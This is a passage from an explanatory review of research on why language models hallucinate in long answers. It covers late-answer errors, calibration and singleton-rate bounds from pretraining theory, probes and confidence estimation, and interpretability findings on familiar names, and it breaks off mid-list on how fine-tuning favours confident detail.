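The five-question answers that ul Islam and colleagues studied also contain runs of errors. The chance that the next fact was right fell to 24% after three wrong facts in a row and rose to 57% after four right ones. They call this momentum, but a model that gets three facts wrong about an obscure topic is likely to get the fourth wrong too, even if its earlier mistakes have no influence on later ones. Zhao and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their formula compares each claim with the average for the answer it appears in, which is probably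 one reason their correlation is so much weaker.

### Errors late in summaries and image descriptions

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that errors are most common at the end of long summaries, even though a model summarizing a document has the facts in front of it and should be less likely to run out of them. They divided each summary into five equal parts and used a program to score how well the document supports the claims in each part. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, summarizing documents of about 8,000 tokens, the scores from first part to last were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini showed a similar decline. Mistral 7B mostly didn't, and often had its lowest score near the beginning.

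Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles in the same way, to check whether the drop at the end comes from how summaries are written or scored. Summaries may put solid facts first and looser remarks last, and the scoring compares each claim with one piece of the document at a time, which is hard on a closing sentence that draws on several. The scores of the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end. The researchers suggest that Llama attends more and more to its own text and less to the document. Llama's attention did shift this way by the final sentence and Mistral's didn't, but a difference between two models is weak evidence of a cause. Summarizing the document in chunks and merging the results reduced the gap between the last part and the rest from 10.3 points to 2.0.

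Image descriptions show a similar pattern, but Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) explain it differently. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, they had three models describe 500 photographs and recorded where in the description the models mentioned objects that weren't there. These false objects tended to come late. They came earlier when the researchers cropped each photograph to the middle third, and also when the request included two sentences about the picture and asked for other details. The researchers argue that this shouldn't happen if length alone causes the errors. They attribute the errors to context, because the model generates details to make the description complete without repeating what the text already contains.

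That looks a lot like facts exhaustion in another setting. Cropping the photograph leaves fewer real objects to mention, and so does describing some of them in advance. When the request included more sentences of description, the false objects appeared even earlier. This evidence shows where the false objects appear, but little about how many there are.

Errors are sometimes more common earlier in an answer than at its end. In *HalDec-Bench* (2025), a collection of image captions labelled sentence by sentence, wrong sentences are most common in the second to fourth positions. Later sentences are often general closing remarks, which give a model less to get wrong.

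### Newer models, with search and reasoning

Answers have become much longer since Zhao and colleagues ran their experiment. A 500-word English text has about 3,000 characters. In August 2026, *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents, measured average answer lengths of 6,522 characters for the briefest model, 12,264 for Claude Opus 5 and 23,679 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such agents can run out of the material their searches found.

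With retrieved documents, the effect of length seems to vary considerably. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared concise and verbose answers on three sets of questions. Longer answers were clearly less faithful to the documents on one set, with a correlation of −0.56. On the other two, the correlations were about −0.25 and not statistically significant. Concise answers were more faithful overall, but this lead reversed after adjustment for length. Asking for a verbose answer reduces faithfulness mainly by making the answer longer, so the adjustment removes most of the effect that matters to users.

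Length does not affect every model's accuracy. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), models rewrote doctors' replies to patients in a more empathetic tone. The shortest replies caused the most trouble because they gave the models the least to work with. The models tended to pad replies under 200 characters, producing texts with roughly one and a half to two times as many facts, and most models invented some of the additions. Mistral's precision was 0.65 on short replies and 0.88 on long ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 throughout.

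Reasoning adds text too, though the user may never see it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compared two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, on six sets of requests for long answers:

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (direct) | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |
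| Qwen 2.5 32B (direct) | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |

QwQ made more false claims but also more true ones. DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate and also made fewer true claims, so a tendency to add detail can't explain its errors. Chen and colleagues suspect that its training focused on mathematics and code at the expense of facts.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning reduced errors about what the model could read off directly, from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. But it increased errors about cause and effect, from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. *PhantomBench* (2026) also found more hallucination in reasoning models than in others, but a larger reasoning budget didn't increase it, which suggests that extra text isn't harmful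 in itself. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

Training can also add detail without adding errors. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards for precision, detail and relevance, one version made about 61 claims per answer instead of 46, while unsupported claims fell from 22 to 17. But a model acting as judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 45.7% of the time, partly because the trained model added true facts that had little to do with the question.

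## What pretraining leaves a model knowing, and guessing

A model trained only on true sentences can still write false ones. Pretraining rewards it for predicting how a text continues, and some continuations follow no pattern that it could learn. OpenAI compares this with sorting photographs of pets. With millions of labelled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays instead, the program would keep making mistakes however advanced it was, because a photograph doesn't show when a pet was born. Similarly, large models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, but they can get a little-known chemist's date of birth wrong, because no pattern predicts it.

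This doesn't show that pretraining leads to false statements, since some models never make any. OpenAI mentions a model that answers everything with "I don't know" and another that recites random passages from error-free training text. But both predict new text very badly, and pretraining selects for good prediction.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) argued that good prediction and truthful writing conflict. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard predicts well when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences of this kind unprompted will nearly always describe a lunch that never happened.

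### Why prediction favours calibration

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The standard loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. The loss is small when the model gives the training texts high probability, and it grows without limit as the probability of any one of them approaches zero.

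Suppose the text so far is "She was born on", only the day and month matter, and the model has no information about either. Suppose also that texts with this opening always continue with a date. Using natural logarithms, the average loss depends as follows on where the model puts its probability:

| How the model distributes its probability | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Evenly over 365 dates | 5.90 |
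| Half on one date, the rest evenly over the others | 6.57 |
| 90% on "a date I don't know", the rest evenly over 365 dates | 8.20 |

Spreading probability evenly over all 365 dates gives the lowest loss and accurately reflects that the model doesn't know the date. But a date sampled from that distribution is wrong 364 times out of 365.

The same pressure favours calibration in general. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on those questions, and training should find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement remains, but they have only partial proofs that training finds the improvements. Their account also requires that the model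 can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

Their experiments support the account. They measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. In over 650 evaluations, nearly all models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly. This held for trivia and for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, although they knew less. Calibration often broke down after post-training or when models worked through mathematics problems step by step.

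### From judging texts to writing them

A model that writes text can also judge it. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can accept a text as valid if its probability is above some cut-off, and reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that judges badly in this way must also write falsehoods. Their result uses these quantities:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, which are plausible texts containing at least one falsehood. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
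- p is the probability distribution that the training texts come from, which gives errors no probability. p̂ is the model's distribution.
- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of texts the model misjudges in an "Is-It-Valid" test. Half the test texts are valid ones sampled from p, and half are random picks from E. The model accepts a text x if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|.
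- δ is the difference between the total probability that p gives to the accepted texts and the total that p̂ gives them. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and it is zero when the two totals match.

The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof deals separately with the two ways to misjudge a text. An error that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. For valid texts that the model rejects, the proof uses calibration. If rejected texts make up 20% of the training distribution, a calibrated model also writes rejected texts 20% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all the valid ones together have at most |V|/|E|, and the rest are errors. The factor of 2 arises because valid texts make up only half of the test.

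As a made-up example of the theorem, suppose every text is one sentence giving one person's birthday, there are 1,000 people, and the training distribution mentions them equally often. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 200. There are 1,000 valid sentences and 364,000 errors, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the model spreads its probability evenly over all dates for each of the 200 people, it classifies every sentence about them as an error, including the true ones. It misclassifies a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 19.7%, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

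The model could also treat the 200 people differently:

| What the model writes about the 200 people | Error rate | δ |
|---|---|---|
| A random date for each | 19.9% | 0 |
| 1 January for each | about 19.9% | about 0.20 |
| Nothing, because it writes only about the other 800 | 0% | 0.20 |

The model that never mentions the 200 people makes no errors, but it is miscalibrated. It gives zero probability to a fifth of the texts it should predict, so its loss is infinite and pretraining would move it away from this behaviour. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models, since later training doesn't have to preserve calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring is one reason guessing survives later training.

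Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't stop a model from guessing. If 10% of the texts that respond to a question about someone's birthday say the writer doesn't know, a calibrated model will also abstain 10% of the time. That rate reflects how often the writers didn't know the answer. The model may know far less, but it will still name a date the other 90% of the time.

### Facts that appear once

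Nobody has a list of the birthdays missing from the training text, but we can estimate the chance that the next birthday mentioned will be one of them. Suppose the text contains ten mentions of birthdays: four of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of three other people's. Three of the ten mentions are about people who appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next mention is about somebody new is 3 in 10. The reasoning is to treat one of the ten, picked at random, as the next mention. Three times out of ten, the other nine contain nothing about that person. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

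Kalai and Vempala used it to show that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. They called such facts monofacts. Their version had no prompts and no abstentions. Kalai and colleagues added both, and called the share the singleton rate, sr. With N training examples, their bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

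Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday, and min|E_c| is the smallest such number among the questions. The bound holds with at least 99% probability if the facts are arbitrary, meaning that the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the others. The paper's supplement explains the main trick in the proof. A model's output can't depend on answers it has never seen, so we can imagine that those answers are chosen at random after training ends. No training method could then do better than guess them.

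Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This figure leaves out the correction terms. For a perfectly calibrated model, the full formula gives a minimum of 18.9% with a billion training examples but only 7.7% with a million, because the allowance for chance is much larger. The 20% estimate is close to the best a calibrated model can do, since one constructed in the supplement has an error rate of about 20%.

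The model in the supplement memorizes every fact it has seen, even once, and makes errors only about people whose birthdays it never saw. Facts that appear once matter to this result because their number indicates how many others are missing.

Nearly all country capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the formula sets no minimum error rate. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. Details in obituaries or the notes of town meetings, by contrast, may appear in only one place. Collecting more text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that developers remove duplicates from training text, and that in many kinds of data the share of items that appear once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

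### Longer answers and rarer facts

Nearly every text about the chemist will mention her profession, but her adviser and exact birth date may appear only in an obituary, or nowhere. As her biography gets longer, it moves from kinds of facts with a low singleton rate to kinds with a high one. With made-up rates for a biography of forty claims, a calibrated model that knows only what it has read would make at least roughly this many errors:

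| Kind of detail | Claims | Singleton rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession, country, main discovery | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Education and career | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Exact dates, family, colleagues | 15 | 30% | 4.5 |

A ten-claim biography limited to the best-known kinds of facts would have 0.1 expected errors, compared with 6.1 for the forty-claim version. This gives a statistical reason for the facts exhaustion that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-4o, although the theorem doesn't apply to post-training, which GPT-4o has also been through.

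The calculation probably understates how often the model gets questions about obscure people wrong. The theorem weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, where famous people take up much of the space. If a user asks about an obscure chemist, the details are more likely than average to be missing.

However, few facts are completely arbitrary. If the training data shows that the chemist finished her doctorate in 1947, the model can infer that she was probably born in the 1920s, even if the data doesn't include her date of birth. The day and month of her birth are much closer to arbitrary. The theorem therefore best fits the kind of fact a model adds when asked for more detail.

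### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that pick each item in a list based only on the item before it. They trained these models on 10,000 statements about films, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A real film with the wrong director, for example, counted as a hallucination. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too. The theorem subtracts miscalibration from the share of once-only facts, so a hallucination rate of 50% is compatible with it.

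Miao and Kearns then trained small versions of T5 and GPT-2, two older language models, on invented biographies with seven details each, such as birth date, college and employer. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. The theorem also implies that a model could hallucinate less if it were less well calibrated. To test this, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training, which made the model overconfident about them. The smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

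That figure is unlikely to apply to a chatbot. With GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. The models in these tests also chose whom to write about. Repetition makes a model more likely to write about the people it has seen most, so it can make fewer errors by writing about easier subjects. When a user asks for the chemist's biography, the model can't choose the subject. When Miao and Kearns had the T5 model complete a statement about a named person, its accuracy stayed about the same with repetition but kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

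Kalai and colleagues say that this study largely corroborates the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. Kalai and Vempala were also its two journal reviewers. The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism operates in small models with neatly structured facts, but they don't establish how much of the hallucination in large models the mechanism explains.

### Errors without calibration

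The title of the 2024 paper suggests that calibration is what makes models hallucinate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is too narrow. Within Kalai and Vempala's framework, what matters is how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call its innovation rate. If g(U) is that rate and g(H) is the probability that the model writes a falsehood, then on average

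g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/|U|)

where K is the largest number of true statements there could be and |U| is the number of statements the model has not seen. For birthdays, K/|U| is about 1/365, so almost every new statement is false. The model that gives 1 January as the birthday of all 200 unknown people is an example. It is badly miscalibrated, yet it makes as many errors as the model that guesses at random. Giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops stating things it hasn't seen.

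Under its weaker assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound shrinks as the training data grow, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't depend on the amount of data. More data can still help by leaving fewer gaps for the model to fill.

The result depends on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but clearly wrong for arithmetic, since a model can work out a sum it has never seen. It is also wrong for a new sentence that rephrases a known fact. The paper's experiment tests the assumption only lightly. Simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews generated text, and people and language models judged whether it could be a review. The share that failed closely tracked the share that was new, but a text can easily pass as a review and still be untrue.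 Pretraining provides no feedback on whether statements are true, and Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback could reduce hallucination while still letting a model produce new statements.

### Errors about facts that appear often

Made-up references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations. The singleton rate doesn't explain them, because even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's web page, in a CV and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suggest that its parameters may lack the capacity to store them all alongside everything else. Kalai and colleagues likewise point to poor representation, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If they are right, looking references up in a database should help even if the database contains nothing beyond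 the training text.

The validity theorem also covers this kind of failure, because it applies whatever causes the misjudgements. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because that depends on the "She" or "He" earlier in the sentence. It gets at least half of these sentences wrong, however often they appear in its training text.

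Larger models seem to have more trouble recalling facts than storing them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the preceding part of the article. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might have to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, and also which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning such models failed to recall 26% to 34%. The much smaller Gemma 3 models had stored fewer facts. The version with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of them, and the version with 27 billion had failed to store 23%.

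Part of the gap between storing and knowing comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only after success on all four questions. That can't easily explain the difference between popular and obscure pages, because facts from both were held to the same standard. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of those stored facts, it could recall 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the obscure ones.

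Some of a chatbot's errors about obscure people may therefore concern facts that it has stored. A half-written biography provides some of the context in which the model learned those facts, so it might help with recall. However, the small models that ul Islam and colleagues tested mostly did better on single questions. Reasoning before answering helps more clearly. It let models trained to reason recover 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. A birth date that appeared in a single obituary is less likely to have been stored than anything in Wikipedia.

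## Whether a model can tell which details it is guessing

If a model states the chemist's birth date as flatly as her profession, it may have no internal signal that separates the guess from the fact, or it may have one that doesn't affect what it writes. If the signal exists, developers could train the model to use it to drop or hedge the details it has little confidence in. Otherwise, the correction has to come from outside the model, for example from a search.

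To find out which is true, researchers test whether some measure of confidence is higher for true claims than for false ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the model gives the profession 0.95, the university 0.80, the adviser 0.50 and the birth date 0.05, and only the profession and the adviser are right. The true claim has higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a true and a false claim, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every confidence would not change this score, because it measures discrimination, not calibration. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, which gives the calibration error.

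### Four ways to read confidence

Token probabilities require no extra computation because the model already produces them, but they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. After "She", a model may split its probability among "was born", "grew up" and "studied", any of which could begin a true sentence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) scored answers by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this measure had an AUROC of 0.94 on trivia questions but only 0.74 on long answers.

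A second method is to have the model write the biography several more times and check how many versions support each claim. This can't catch an error the model makes every time, and it may flag a true detail as a guess if the other versions leave it out. Asking a separate question about each claim should avoid that second problem, but good questions are hard to write. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". "What was her profession?" has several right answers, because she is also a comedian and a writer, while "Was she an actor?" reveals the answer.

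Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes as it processes text to estimate whether a claim is true. A probe can score every name and date as the model writes it. However, it needs many labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained look for invented names, dates and citations, so they can miss false connections between real things. For example, they might not flag a real professor whom a biography wrongly names as the chemist's teacher.

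Finally, anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but a single percentage for the whole biography doesn't show which of its forty claims are doubtful. Getting a percentage for each claim means splitting up the text and asking forty times. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) notes that most existing methods for estimating uncertainty do not apply directly to individual claims in a long answer.

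### Calibration before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is an early and influential study from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. The researchers worked mainly with pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then asked it whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Most ratings were close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but they were reasonably well calibrated with twenty. Showing the model several of its own answers before it rated one also helped, but less for long solutions to coding and mathematics problems than for short answers.

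Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but the same predictor's AUROC fell to 0.62 on school mathematics problems. To check whether such predictors were only learning which questions are hard for any model, they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so at least part of the signal was specific to the model.

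In the same study, models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but flattening their probabilities by the same amount on three tests largely fixed this. This suggests that the training had exaggerated the models' confidence without erasing the information in it. The researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that such a simple adjustment couldn't undo.

In 2023 OpenAI published calibration charts for GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, and these became the standard evidence that post-training harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites them to support the claim that calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. The charts cover multiple-choice questions, where a single token can be the whole answer, so they provide little evidence about calibration in a long answer such as a biography.

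Later models show the same problem. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured a calibration error of 21% for GPT-4o and cut it to 7% using a much smaller pretrained model. The chat format may be partly responsible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had tested post-trained models only in that format, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* reports that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the chat format presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from a user.

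Better calibration would not be enough, though, as two 2026 models show. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the chance that they would answer a question correctly, had them answer it, and then asked for the chance that the answer was right. The results for factual questions were:

| Model | Calibration error, before and after answering | AUROC, before and after answering |
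|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.57, 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.66, 0.70 |

Claude's percentages were close to its true accuracy on average. But even after answering, it gave a right answer a higher percentage than a wrong one only about 70% of the time. The gains from answering first are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so they may not be real for these two models.

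### A familiar name with unknown details

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one mechanism that determines whether a model answers a question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, by building an approximate copy of it from 30 million "features". These are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or an intention. The researchers mapped which features strengthen or weaken others, then checked the results by turning features up or down in the real model.

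When asked "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?", Haiku output an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him. When the researchers removed the chat format and gave it the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it completed the sentence with "pickleball". In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question names Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers suppress that group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". Turning up the "known" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

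The researchers then asked Haiku for the title of a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, and it answered that it couldn't confidently name one. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the "known" features down far enough, Haiku declined to answer.

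Haiku apparently responded to a familiar name as if it had the details. If this happens more widely, the riskiest subject for a biography may be someone who appears only briefly in the model's training data. The model would refuse by default to describe an unknown chemist, but a slightly familiar chemist's name could switch off that refusal and lead the model to invent details such as who her adviser was.

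The evidence for this account is limited. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. To get these effects, they had to change the features very strongly compared with their normal activity. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make Haiku refuse, so the pathway is probably only part of the mechanism. The idea has some support from another model. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in a small Google model, though they tested them only in English. All the Haiku examples ask for a single fact, whereas a model writing a biography has to make the same decision dozens of times after it has already agreed to write.

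### Separating true from false claims in long answers

Bouchard and colleagues tested how well agreement between repeated answers identifies which individual claims are unreliable. They had five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, write 500 biographies and 400 answers on science and geography, each with ten extra versions for comparison. The best method's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and the subject. Most of the gain came from the first five extra versions. Stated confidence did worse, and calibration was moderate at best.

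Even so, dropping the less confident half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. In a 40-claim biography, this would remove about 9 of the 11 errors, but also 11 of the 29 true claims.

Probes seem to do better. Obeso and colleagues used requests that ask for "as many specific details and examples as possible", which is the kind of request that encourages guessing. Claude Sonnet 4, equipped with web search, labelled each name, date or citation in the answers as supported or not. The AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, were:

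| Method | Trivia | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of next-token probabilities | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Simple probe | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Probe with extra trainable parameters in the model | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The best probe caught 72% of the unsupported details when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. If the forty-claim biography had four errors, such a probe would flag about three of them and about four of the 36 true claims, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. The labels are also imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted errors in correct text, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

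Both studies give one score for a whole set of answers, so a method could score well by giving low confidence to everything in an answer about an obscure person and high confidence to everything about a famous one. That would not help a reader who wants to know which details in the chemist's biography to distrust. Amit and colleagues therefore also compared items within single long answers, using token probabilities and stated confidence in tasks such as multiplying matrices. Many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, which the researchers describe as barely better than random guessing. These tasks involve no facts about the world, so the figures may not carry over to biographies, but there too a method's score across many answers can differ from its score within one.

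They also found that reasoning made models more accurate but worse at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones by confidence. AUROC, which measures this ranking, was on average 23% lower than in similar models that didn't reason. Since many current models reason before they answer, their remaining errors may be harder to pick out by confidence. Developers can train this skill directly. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) does so by having a model attach a confidence to each claim.

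### Before the claim is written, or afterwards

A model can leave out a guessed date only if it is warned before writing it. Checking whether repeated biographies agree comes too late for the first draft, though it could improve a second. A probe works during writing, but it may react only after the model has written the wrong detail. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last two digits may be wrong, so the probe may not react until they are written.

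On SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Obeso and colleagues tried stopping the model mid-answer and having it say "I don't know" whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

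Some information about whether an answer will be correct is available before the model writes it. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a confidence estimator for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it on two kinds of questions. The estimator had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.65 from the question alone, and 0.88 and 0.73 when it could also use the answer. The early estimate took at most 44 milliseconds, while the later one took tens to hundreds of seconds. For reasoning tasks, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a probe that reached an AUROC of 0.787 after the first step, 98% of what it achieved with the complete reasoning.

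Much of this early signal may only reflect how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a model's early internal activity added little to predictions across questions once difficulty was taken into account, although it still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. This is a good reason to doubt claims of introspection, but it matters less for guessing, because detecting only that exact birth dates of obscure people are hard to get right is enough to justify writing "the 1920s".

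These early results come from questions with one answer each, so they don't show that a model halfway through a biography has a usable signal that the next detail is a guess.

### How much of the signal reaches the answer

The clearest evidence that models don't report all the information they have about whether their answers are right comes from comparing probes with stated confidence on the same answers. Kale did this with five open models of up to 32 billion parameters. On factual questions, the probes had an AUROC about 0.10 higher than the percentages the models stated after answering, and a calibration error 0.17 lower. The comparison favours the probes because they had learned from answers marked right or wrong, while the models only had to state a number. It still shows that the models' internals contained information missing from their stated percentages.

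A model's stated confidence may partly measure something other than accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models stated their confidence and later chose whether to commit to their answers or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while adjusted token probabilities did track correctness. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the pattern of internal activity indicating accuracy is almost unrelated to the one behind stated confidence.

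*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a model can also judge its answer before anyone asks it to. The researchers trained a probe to predict whether a model would accept or reject its own answer, using activity recorded before the model was told to check it. Among 1,764 wrong answers, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.83 with the later verdict but only 0.02 with the probability the model had given the answer when writing it, so the token probabilities don't reveal the signal the probe detected.

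Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on one model detected invented details in other models' answers nearly as well, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The probes therefore seem to detect features that invented details share, so a successful probe doesn't prove that a model has its own record of what it knows. In informal tests, the researchers also noticed that some models became more likely to admit uncertainty when probe training could change their parameters freely. This is weak evidence that the signal the probes detect can affect what a model writes.

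A substantial share of confident errors therefore occur because models don't report their uncertainty, at least in the open models that researchers can probe. Those models state many invented names and dates flatly even though their internal activity contains signs that these details are doubtful, and training could use those signs. But the best probe still misses more than a quarter of the unsupported details, and Haiku's answer about Karpathy shows how a familiar name can trigger an answer even when the model lacks the facts. Catching errors that have no usable internal signal requires a search or some other outside check.

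## How examples and human ratings favour confident detail

Suppose developers are training an assistant on sample biographies, one of which gives a little-known physicist's date of birth as 3 May 1908. Training raises the probability the model assigns to that date, whether or not it learned anything about him in pretraining. After thousands of such samples, the model may learn that a biography includes an exact date of birth, and supply one for the chemist too.

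John Schulman, whom Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* describes as the lead developer of ChatGPT, made this argument in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Developers train the model to reproduce answers that people wrote.
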